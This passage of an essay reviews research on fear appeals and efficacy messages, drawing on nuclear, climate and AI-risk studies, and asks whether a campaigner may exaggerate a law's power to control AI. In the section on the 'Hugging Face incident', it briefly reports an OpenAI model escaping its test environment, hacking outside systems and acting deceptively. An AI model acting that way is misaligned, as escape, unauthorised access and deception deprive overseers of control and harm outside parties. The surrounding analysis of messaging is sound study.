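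*The Use Of Fear Appeals* describes another shelter experiment from 1965, by Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller. Ninety members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan, heard a taped interview in favour of community shelters. The frightening version included 13 statements about the injury or death of the listener's spouse and children. Hewgill and Miller introduced the speaker either as a professor of nuclear research or as a high-school student who had learned about the subject for a term paper.

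The frightening version changed attitudes more than the mild one when the professor was the speaker, but the two versions did equally well when the student was. The student's frightening version didn't make listeners significantly more anxious than the mild one, so the experiment may show only that teenagers have trouble frightening parents about nuclear war. It still counts against the idea that fear appeals about nuclear war always fail.

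In *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes*, a thesis on community shelters, Ralph Wahrman found strong resistance to fear appeals, mainly in the form of doubt about the recommendations. Many participants resisted in several ways at once, including some who changed their minds. Under the EPPM, much of this would count as fear control. But a sensible person would also doubt that a shelter would help if the case for it were weak, and a questionnaire can't easily distinguish the two reactions.

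### Why most people did nothing about nuclear war

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults. People put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. Nationally, about 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons was 77 per cent. Even so, most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it, not even signing a petition.

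Fear control would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary lack of interest in politics. Fiske notes that most people do little beyond voting on any issue. She also found no evidence that people expected their own actions on nuclear war to have consequences. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, attributed the inaction to a sense that one person's action does not matter. They concluded that teaching people about the danger would achieve little unless it also gave them a sense of personal efficacy. This supports the campaigner, but it rests on decision theory rather than an experiment with messages.

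Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti made a fuller case for hope in *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued against the "bombing run", activists' name for a speech describing what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded where the audience was sitting. Physicians for Social Responsibility had helped make it famous, but in 1984 the group's executive director said the time for the speech had passed, because someone had interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

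Sandman and Valenti accepted that the most frightening messages had generally persuaded people best in experiments up to then, but argued that those experiments dealt with a different situation. A typical experimenter finds students who care little about tetanus or seat belts and uses fear to make them care more. Vivid descriptions of house fires can persuade people to buy smoke alarms, but they don't help someone whose house is already burning.

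Sandman and Valenti thought most Americans were in a similar position. People knew that nuclear war would kill them, found the thought intolerable and tried not to feel anything about it, a condition the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing. Sandman and Valenti believed that frightening people further would deepen the numbness.

This is plausible but hard to test, because numb and indifferent people may give a pollster the same answers. Sandman and Valenti predicted, in what they called a wager, that frightening speeches would revive committed activists and startle the apathetic but make the numb more numb. If they were right, the effect of a bare warning depends on how many of each group hear it. People hearing about AI catastrophe for the first time can't yet be numb to it, but those who have followed the subject for years may be. Researchers can't ethically settle the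 question by terrifying people who are already terrified.

The hope Sandman and Valenti recommended also differs from the campaigner's. They wrote that organisers should describe a credible world without nuclear weapons and meanwhile offer people tasks that seem achievable and worthwhile. They ruled out "empty promises that everything will be all right". Their example was the nuclear freeze campaign, which they believed attracted millions of activists in 1982 because the hope it offered was credible. By 1985 many of those people could no longer base their hopes on a freeze. Some found other approaches, and some stopped taking part. A hopeful message can therefore lose people later if events don't bear it out, although we can't tell from one campaign how often this happens.

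### Did antinuclear activists act because they had hope?

Sandman and Valenti cited a 1983 study in which Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and worried about it more. They also believed more strongly that people could prevent it and that citizens' action would make the difference. The activists combined high perceived threat with high perceived efficacy, as the EPPM would predict for people in danger control.

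But the activism may have produced the hope. Sandman and Valenti themselves argued that action often comes first. People who collect signatures for petitions notice that passers-by are more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before, perhaps because they want to justify having signed. Similarly, someone who attends a rally to please a friend may come to believe that rallies work. Tyler and McGraw's activists also tended to think that citizens have a moral duty to work against nuclear war, and a sense of duty can make people act even when they aren't very confident of success.

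*The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (2000) reports evidence against a link between hope and action. Participants answered questions about their attitudes to nuclear weapons, the support they expected from others and how effective they thought antinuclear action was. They then stated their intentions and had several opportunities to act. Attitudes predicted both intentions and behaviour, but perceived effectiveness predicted neither. Together with the survey of activists, this result leaves it unclear whether confidence in success leads people to join a movement.

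In an experiment, McClenney and colleagues gave participants one of three messages about nuclear arms control: one meant to increase their sense of efficacy, one meant to frighten them, or one with plain information. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to take action than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. The researchers attributed the difference to the way society teaches men to respond to fear.

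The wider research on fear appeals also found a gender difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that each increase of ten percentage points in the share of women in a sample raised the effect of fear appeals by about 0.03, which implies a gap of about 0.3 between all-female and all-male audiences. This makes the nuclear result more believable, but it still needs to be replicated because the difference appeared only after participants were divided by sex. If the difference is real, the same warning, given alone, can backfire with one sex and work with the other. The nuclear experiment did not combine fear and efficacy in one message, so it did not test whether adding hope would have changed the men's reaction.

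*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a record of the same research, covers a related study of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack. The film had no detectable effect on viewers, but people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it. Efficacy may therefore influence who is willing to hear a warning. Experiments that assign people to messages can't measure this, because participants don't choose what they watch or read.

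### Fear and efficacy in climate messages

Unlike nuclear war and AI catastrophe, climate change is gradual and already visible, but as with the other two, one person can do little to prevent it, since one household's emissions hardly matter. Researchers have tested hopeful messages most directly for climate change.

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) argued against frightening climate messages in *Fear Won't Do It*. They studied how people in Britain responded to pictures and other symbols of climate change. Frightening images drew attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Images that connected climate change with everyday life engaged them more. The research is good evidence of how people felt about such pictures, but it can't establish that the frightening ones reduced action, because it didn't compare what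 people did after a frightening message with what they did after none.

*Climate Catastrophe*, a study from Victoria University of Wellington, tested fear and efficacy separately. Participants in an online survey received a high-fear or a low-fear message about the effects of climate change, with or without a specific efficacy message. They then reported their intentions to take individual action, such as saving energy at home, and collective action, such as joining a protest.

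The level of fear had no overall effect on intentions to act individually or collectively. The efficacy message, which described what action could achieve, increased intentions to act collectively but did not significantly increase intentions to act individually. This is the most direct support that any of these experiments gives the campaigner, who wants people to take political action on a shared danger. It also suggests that efficacy statements may matter more when people are less sure beforehand that they can make a difference.

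*Climate Catastrophe* presents its findings as stronger support for the EPPM than they are. The model predicts that fear and efficacy interact, but in this study the efficacy message helped by itself and the level of fear made no difference. That result fits the simpler view that people are more willing to do things they expect to work. According to Sandman and Valenti, an earlier review reached the same view, finding strong evidence that people prefer effective solutions but inconsistent evidence that efficacy lets them tolerate more fear.

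Two Dutch experiments suggest that the strength of the arguments for a remedy can matter too. Meijnders, Midden and Wilke (2001) tried to persuade people to save energy, and varied both the fear in a message about climate change and the strength of the arguments for saving energy. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear had an effect of 0.47 in one experiment when the arguments were strong and −0.27 when they were weak. In the other experiment, the effects were 0.47 and 0.46. Each figure is based on only 40 to 54 people, so the contrast in the first experiment could be due to chance. If it isn't, frightened readers pay closer attention to the reasons for a remedy, and simply assuring them that it works might do little to persuade them.

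### A comparison across 63 countries

*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test, in which 59,440 people in 63 countries were assigned to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that earned donations for planting trees.

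One intervention tried to provoke negative emotions with bleak facts about climate change. Another raised collective efficacy by describing cases where people acting together had succeeded. These cases supported the claim that action can work, but did not guarantee that it will.

The bleak facts increased willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 per cent, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it, perhaps because participants had already spent time and effort on the intervention.

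Examples of successful collective action were not the most effective message on any of the four outcomes, so the study gives little reason to think that hope about what groups can do is uniquely powerful. The study also contradicts the claim that frightening messages about shared dangers achieve nothing, although sharing a post takes only one click, while planting a tree required work. Speakers could draw opposite lessons from the bleak message, depending on whether they want a warning to spread or want people to put in effort.

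More recent evidence on collective efficacy is more favourable. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy* (Goldwert et al., 2025) compared 17 interventions among more than 30,000 Americans, this time measuring advocacy instead of belief. The most consistently effective intervention emphasised both what people can achieve together and the emotional rewards of taking part. Because it combined the two, the result doesn't show how much collective efficacy contributed. A speaker who doubts that a law will succeed can still truthfully say that people often find it rewarding to work for a cause together.

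These climate results only partly support the first half of step 2. Statements about what people can do together sometimes increase political action on a shared danger. But warnings on their own do not reliably backfire, and their effect depends heavily on what the researchers ask people to do.

### When good news makes people complacent

A hopeful message about climate change can be news of progress, such as "emissions have stopped rising", or an efficacy statement, such as "cutting emissions would limit the damage". An efficacy statement is about whether action would work, so it can be true even when nobody is acting. News of progress may suggest that action works, but it can also suggest that the danger is smaller than people thought or that others are dealing with it.

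In *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave some of their 431 participants an optimistic message about progress in curbing global carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. The optimistic message did not raise participants' sense of efficacy (their feeling of being able to help), contrary to what advocates of hope would expect. It lowered their sense of risk and their distress, and left them less motivated to help reduce climate change than those who read the pessimistic message.

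We would expect this complacency effect if threat is what motivates people to act. The optimistic message resembled the official assurances after Chernobyl and wasn't mainly about what further action could achieve, so it doesn't follow that efficacy statements make people complacent. Hornsey and Fielding also didn't measure behaviour, so the loss of motivation may have had no practical effect.

For AI, the result counts most clearly against telling an audience that safety research is going well or that governments have started to take the problem seriously. Even if true, such news could make people relax. A promise that a future law will keep AI under control is different, because nobody has passed the law yet, but it may carry some of the same risk if listeners hear it as a prediction that everything will turn out well. A conditional claim, such as "a treaty would lower the risk", is less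 likely to be heard that way, since it gives listeners no reason to think that the treaty will happen without their help.

The order of good and bad news may also matter. Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals*, compared climate messages with different endings. Pessimistic endings made people see a greater risk and, in one experiment, strengthened their belief that their own actions matter. Greater emotional arousal appeared to explain these effects. The results conflict with the common advice to end hopefully, but they concern emotional tone more than efficacy statements, since an ending can be optimistic without saying what action would achieve. They also suggest that perceived efficacy can rise without a hopeful sentence, perhaps because people look harder for something to do once they take a danger seriously.

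### Constructive hope, false hope and doubt

In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) used surveys of more than 1,000 American adults to distinguish two kinds of hope. Constructive hope comes from believing that people are able and willing to deal with climate change, while false hope comes from expecting God or nature to take care of it. Support for climate policies and willingness to act politically tended to be higher among people with more constructive hope and lower among people with more false hope.

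The term "false hope" can mislead here, because it describes where the hope comes from, not whether the evidence supports it. Suppose the campaigner persuades her audience that citizens will pass a law that will keep AI under control. Even if the law is useless, her listeners have constructive hope in Marlon and colleagues' sense, because they expect human action to solve the problem. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that her unsupported claim would make people passive. It doesn't show that the claim would make them active either, because people who already want to act on climate change may find it easier to believe that others will join them.

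The meta-analysis *Hopium or Empowering Hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) found that, on average, people who felt more hopeful about climate change were also somewhat more engaged with it. ("Hopium" is a mocking name for hope that, like a drug, keeps people from facing a problem.) This is evidence against the idea that hope as such makes people complacent. It is also compatible with Hornsey and Fielding's result, because hope can have many sources, including confidence in collective action. But the link doesn't show what a speaker could say to increase engagement.

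Marlon and colleagues' results on doubt may be more useful to a pessimist. They separated the fatalistic belief that humans can't affect climate change from what they called constructive doubt, which includes the worry that people won't do enough. Among the Americans they surveyed, fatalistic doubt was associated with less support for policies and less willingness to act, while constructive doubt was associated with more of both. Someone who tells an audience that a treaty would lower the risk from AI, but that she fears governments won't agree to one in time, is expressing constructive doubt. The surveys can't show, however, that hearing her would make anyone act.

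## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

In the second half of step 2, the campaigner claims that warnings about an AI catastrophe fail to move people, or backfire, unless they come with an efficacy statement. Only one experiment comes close to testing this claim. Most of the others compare different dangers, or measure one audience before and after a warning.

The earliest studies measured only whether people worried more about AI after reading about it. Georgiadis (2023), summarised in *Paper Summary*, showed Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about human extinction from AI and compared their answers before and after. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 100 participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal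 regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Georgiadis had no comparison group that read something else, so her study could not show how much of the change came from such guessing.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran the experiment that bears most directly on the campaigner's premise. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or if they get out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce those risks. The mixed article started with fear and moved on to hope, as advice based on the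 EPPM would suggest.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group 2 per cent chose 7, compared with 9 per cent in the fear group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The fear article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's. This counts against the idea that a bare warning pushes people into fear control, because people who deny or minimise the danger should choose 1 more often.

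Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Roniger attributes the hope article's apparent advantage at least partly to its readers thinking regulation would be more effective and finding the article more credible. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to explain it, since people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation.

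The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fearful feelings raised support for the pause, and hopeful feelings lowered it. Readers of the fear or hope article were also slightly more willing than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it. Roniger reports no such difference for the mixed article.

Readers of the fear article, which offered no hope, were more supportive of regulation and more willing to learn about the danger than people who read none of the articles. This is the best evidence so far that the strong efficacy hypothesis is wrong about AI, at least for an ordinary audience in the short run.

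The weak hypothesis, that warnings work less well without an efficacy statement, is harder to judge from these results, because an experiment can fail to find a significant difference if it is too small. With 300 people in each group, an effect of 0.22 (the gap Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without an efficacy statement) would be significant about three times in four. An effect of 0.17, Bigsby and Albarracín's figure for response efficacy, would be significant only about half the time. A benefit as large as 0.79, which they found within experiments, would almost always be significant. So if the hopeful half of the mixed article worked as an efficacy statement, Roniger's result is evidence against a very large benefit but doesn't rule out a modest one.

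The hope article may not have worked as an efficacy message. It described efforts already under way to reduce the risk, which is closer to news of progress than to a claim that regulation would work. People who learn that capable people are working on the problem have less reason to want development to stop, much like the complacency that Hornsey and Fielding found with climate change. This would also explain why hopeful feelings reduced support for the pause. Whether hope helps may therefore depend on what the speaker wants. A campaigner for a regulator seems to lose little support by adding this kind of hope, but MIRI, which wants a halt, might lose more.

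People who believed regulation works were also more likely to support it. This is the most useful result for campaigners, but it doesn't show that the belief caused the support, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but let readers form their own beliefs. Readers who like the idea of regulation will tend to say both that it works and that they support it.

Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, had trouble settling on a statistical analysis, and had only one summer for her first study of this kind. She also accepts that, because each condition used only one article, the articles differed in more than their emotional tone. Readers found the fear article less credible, for instance, and a better-written one might have had a larger effect. She asked readers what they had felt, partly to separate the effects of emotion from those of the other differences.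 She measured only opinions and intentions, so nobody knows whether any readers went on to take action.

### Is extinction the wrong danger to describe?

Some campaigners think warnings about AI should describe a different danger, whatever remedies those warnings offer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Their choices were meant to indicate what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

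This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, each message gets a score:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did very well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

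The scores are relative because every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, and their respondents didn't sign or send anything. The test therefore can't show whether a message about extinction works better than no message, which is what campaigners need to know. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would have scored about zero without it.

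The test doesn't appear to have varied efficacy. The messages differed in theme and in tactic, such as stressing the risk, appealing to consensus, pointing to what other people think or telling a story. None of the tactics that Trippenbach and colleagues describe involves saying that a remedy works. Respondents may have given existential risk lower ratings because they saw nothing to do about it, or because it seemed remote or implausible. Only the first reason would support adding hope to the messages.

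Trippenbach and colleagues favour the explanations that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The last two describe people who don't find the threat real, so a hopeful sentence would have no effect on them. Avoidance of death is closer to fear control, but it fits poorly with the test's results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates for AI.

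They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. These campaign and policy organisations have a stake in advice about how to campaign. But they have no obvious reason to want extinction to score badly, because they hope that rules prompted by worries about jobs and children will also guard against catastrophe.

According to the University of Zurich, its political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about present harms. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. These results are compatible with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues,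 since a message can rank last and still have an effect.

Messages about extinction may also do badly because extinction is hard to picture. In another experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about harm from AI. Every story raised their concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics. Vividness accounted for the difference, and the perceived controllability of the risk contributed almost nothing. The most compelling story was about a fictional person killed by a nerve agent AI had designed, so a speaker can make even a large-scale danger vivid by describing what it does to one person.

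Campaigners are still interested in which AI danger to emphasise. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a pre-registered randomised trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Willingness to act is closer to campaigners' goal than concern is, but varying the harm doesn't show how a claim about the remedy would affect that willingness.

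### What stark warnings do to beliefs

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a survey from a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

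About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next.

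Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but this group is too small to interpret.

The bleak argument did not drive these newcomers to deny the danger, but people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unusual. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. People put off by the title stayed at home, and they are the most likely to respond to a warning with fear control. A further 40 people completed only the first survey, and some may have disliked what they heard. The survey also had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge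 that social pressure may have raised the second set of answers.

Kestin and Soares also measured perceived threat but not perceived efficacy, and the EPPM depends on both. They asked how likely a catastrophe is if companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", but did not ask whether intervention would work or whether the audience could help bring it about. Someone could answer 70 per cent and still feel confident that governments will step in.

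A warning may also change what people think of a remedy it wasn't meant to discredit. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it. To check that a single reading could shift opinions at all, they gave a separate group the "Doomsday packet", a set of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. They analysed the answers of 97 Americans who read it.

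These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and became less confident that safety testing can prevent harm. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 37 for safety testing, meaning that the data were about 37 times as probable if confidence had changed as if it had not. Confidence fell even though the packet called for "immediate, proactive measures". Under the EPPM, a warning that makes the available remedy seem less effective pushes its audience towards fear control, even if it never mentions efficacy.

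The evidence doesn't fully support that reading. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, and that difference may explain part of the fall. Their evidence on whether readers worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Readers who lose faith in testing might also gain faith in a stricter remedy, such as a ban, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask about one. Losing some confidence in safety tests may also be a reasonable response to what the articles reported.

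### Messages after the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. The incident is named after one of the victims, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People warning about loss of control could now cite a recent event, and one set of message tests took place as the full story was coming out.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, to show how they felt about each part. The script covered current problems such as lost jobs, then future catastrophes, then six specific policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

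In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

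Engagious calls the effect of this change sizable, but the firm did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also rewrote other parts between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them, and admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Even so, the result suggests that the first script failed, as the radon warnings did, because listeners did not take the threat seriously, and that evidence that the danger was real helped.

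Doubts about the remedy remained after people took the threat seriously. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific measures. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These doubts concern response efficacy and collective efficacy. Efficacy statements may therefore matter more now than when AI catastrophe seemed like fiction. But people who ask who will enforce the rules want details, so simply assuring them that the law will work is not enough.

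Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, but participants didn't believe many of these claims. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a pre-registered experiment on 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic but less supportive of regulation. A speaker who softens a warning by praising AI offers the audience hope about the technology rather than hope about controlling it.

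### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have independently varied the threat of an AI catastrophe and the efficacy of a response, and none appears to have compared hopeful and bleak warnings since the summer's incidents. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, presents data from an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that instead varied how visible AI's risks were and who described them. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) comes closer to testing hopeful warnings. In two preregistered experiments, telling people about scientific consensus indirectly increased their support for AI research, partly by making them more hopeful, and hope mattered more when people thought scientists work together effectively. But that support was for research on a beneficial technology, and the messages contained no threat.

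A proper test would give every participant the same instructions, such as how to write to a legislator about a law. One group would then read a warning of catastrophe, and another a mild account of AI. Within each of these groups, some would read no claim about the law, some a conditional claim ("this law would make a disaster less likely") and some a confident one ("this law will keep AI under control"). A third group would read only the instructions.

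| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Warning without a claim, against no message | Whether a bare warning backfires |
| Warning with the conditional claim, against warning without a claim | Whether a cautious efficacy statement adds anything to instructions |
| Warning with the confident claim, against warning with the conditional claim | Whether exaggeration adds anything to the cautious statement |
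| Benefit of a claim in the warning, against its benefit in the mild account | Whether threat and efficacy interact, as the EPPM predicts |

Researchers would need several versions of each text to avoid the problem in Roniger's study, which used only one article per condition. They should also ask participants beforehand how much they know about AI risk and whether they think anything can be done. If fear numbs people who already despair, as Sandman and Valenti predicted, an average over all participants could hide that effect. Researchers could test whether real events change the need for hope by running the experiment both with people who have heard of the Hugging Face incident and with people who have not.

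Experiments on AI risk messages should measure whether people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) offers a model. Its experiments were built around eight political issues, each tied to a real British petition and the organisation behind it. A researcher could similarly count how many people sign a petition for an AI law instead of asking whether they would.

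An experiment that counts actions needs many participants, because few people act. In the earlier illustration, 3.3 per cent write to a legislator after a bare warning and 5.2 per cent after one with an efficacy statement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 1,800 people in each group, or about 12,600 across all seven. That is expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000.

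Step 4 of the campaigner's argument depends on the comparison between the confident and the conditional claim, which would be much harder to make. If 4.6 per cent of people wrote after the conditional claim and 5.2 per cent after the confident one, detecting the difference would take about 20,000 people in each of those two groups. A campaigner who believes that the exaggeration gets people to write is relying on an effect that none of these experiments has measured.

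## Does the research apply to claims that are not well supported?

A campaigner may promise that a law will keep AI under control while doubting that it will. To justify this, she has to show that hopeful sentences persuade people, that the extra letters she gets do some good, and that this good outweighs the harm of deceiving her readers. She claims all three in step 3 of her argument. The experiments on fear appeals give decent evidence about the first claim and almost none about the other two.

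### What the experimenters varied

In a typical experiment on efficacy, some people read that a remedy works, while others read that it works poorly or read nothing about whether it works. The remedy is the same for everyone, so the experiment measures how the statement affects readers, whether or not it is true. None of the experiments described so far varied whether the speaker believed the statement. Hewgill and Miller came closest, but they varied the expertise of the speaker who argued for fallout shelters, not his sincerity.

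Most of the remedies recommended in this research work. Bigsby and Albarracín quote a message that calls vaccination "the single most efficacious measure" against tetanus, and another that tells people how to avoid cyber-attacks by logging out and choosing strong passwords. Researchers who find that such messages raise people's intentions to follow the advice have therefore mostly found that true claims persuade people.

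Some of the claims must have been false, though, because researchers gave different groups different accounts of how well the same remedy worked, and those accounts can't all be accurate. Chu did this with talks about the roundworm drug, and Maddux and Rogers did it with essays on quitting smoking. In both experiments, people's intentions followed whichever version they had received. This supports the campaigner on the first half of step 3. People who can't check a claim respond to its content, and few voters can check a claim about AI regulation.

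A message can strengthen people's intentions to act even when its efficacy claim is poorly supported. Roskos-Ewoldsen, Yu and Rhodes (2004) told some women that breast self-examination is effective and others that it is less effective at detecting cancer. Two years earlier, David Thomas and colleagues had published a trial of about 266,000 women who worked in Shanghai's textile factories, half of whom were taught to examine their breasts. Over roughly a decade, 135 women in the trained half died of breast cancer, compared with 131 in the other half, and the trained women had more biopsies of harmless lumps. The encouraging message produced stronger intentions to self-examine, but it was the less accurate of the two if readers took "effective" to mean that self-examination would save their lives.

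Other psychologists have also invented the threat. In 1986 Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle tested students for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Students who were told they had it rated it as less serious than did students who were told they did not. Researchers can use a made-up disease to study denial, but not to find out what happens when people rely on a bad remedy, because nobody is in danger.

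Ethics rules also generally require researchers to tell participants about any deception when the study ends. Participants therefore seldom act for months on a false claim about a remedy, or learn from a newspaper that the speaker never believed it. A campaigner who makes a claim they doubt has to worry about both outcomes.

The same concern for participants explains why so few experiments use messages that deny efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín cite Popova's 2012 review of the EPPM for the view that trying to lower perceived efficacy is unethical. Popova warns that messages could backfire if they imply that people can't avert a threat and that trying "wouldn't work anyway". This makes sense for condoms, because someone who loses faith in them may stop using them and catch HIV.

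But the reason depends on the condom being effective. If a remedy is useless, raising people's confidence in it puts them at risk, and lowering that confidence helps them. Researchers who mostly study good remedies have little reason to notice this. A campaigner with a doubtful remedy can't assume that their advice to build confidence applies to her.

### Why a useless remedy spoils the argument

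Fear appeal researchers measure how many more people act. The good that results depends on two other quantities:

good done by a claim = extra people who act × good done by each action − cost of the extra actions

A leaflet that persuades 100 more people to take a sugar pill against tetanus can have the same effect size as one that persuades 100 more to get the vaccine. But the sugar pill protects nobody, and anyone who takes it instead of the vaccine is worse off.

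Some false claims about efficacy don't change how much good each action does. If a campaigner says that writing a letter takes five minutes when it takes an hour, her claim about self-efficacy is false, but each letter does as much good as it would have otherwise. The same is true if she exaggerates how many others have written. A false claim about response efficacy is different, because it concerns whether the law the letters support would work. If that law won't keep AI under control, the extra letters she gets by saying it will do less good than her readers think.

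Her lie is therefore most useful when it exaggerates least. If she gives the law a 90 per cent chance of working, "it will work" is a slight exaggeration, and each extra letter supports a law that will probably work. At 1 per cent, the claim is grossly false and each letter supports a law that will almost certainly fail. She has to use her own estimates here, and her 1 per cent already includes the possibility that the law turns out better than she expects.

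A promise about what a law will do also affects people after the law has passed. Readers who believed it will think the problem is solved and may stop paying attention, when by her own forecast they should be pushing for something stronger. Vaccination campaigns don't carry this risk, because people who have had an effective vaccine can reasonably stop worrying about the disease.

### Long odds and high stakes

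A defender can answer that a remedy doesn't have to be likely to work. When billions of lives are at stake, even a law with a small chance of preventing catastrophe justifies writing a letter, as the earlier calculations of expected lives saved showed.

This is correct, but the campaigner can give her readers the same reason. She can write, "This law probably won't be enough, but it might help, and a letter takes ten minutes." The argument supports that modest, true claim. To justify writing "this law will keep AI under control" instead, a defender has to add that readers won't act on a small chance even when they should.

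They may well be right about some readers, in which case the exaggeration leads those people to do what they would have done if they had weighed the odds properly. This is the most attractive version of the defence, but it still falls short of John's well-leading, because the evidence supports only the letter. The reader is left with a false belief, which he may also use to decide what else, if anything, to do about AI.

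People sometimes act on long odds, as when they vote in national elections or buy lottery tickets. An experiment could measure how many would write to a legislator after being told the odds honestly. Campaigners who don't state the odds honestly won't learn the answer.

### Claims that come true when people believe them

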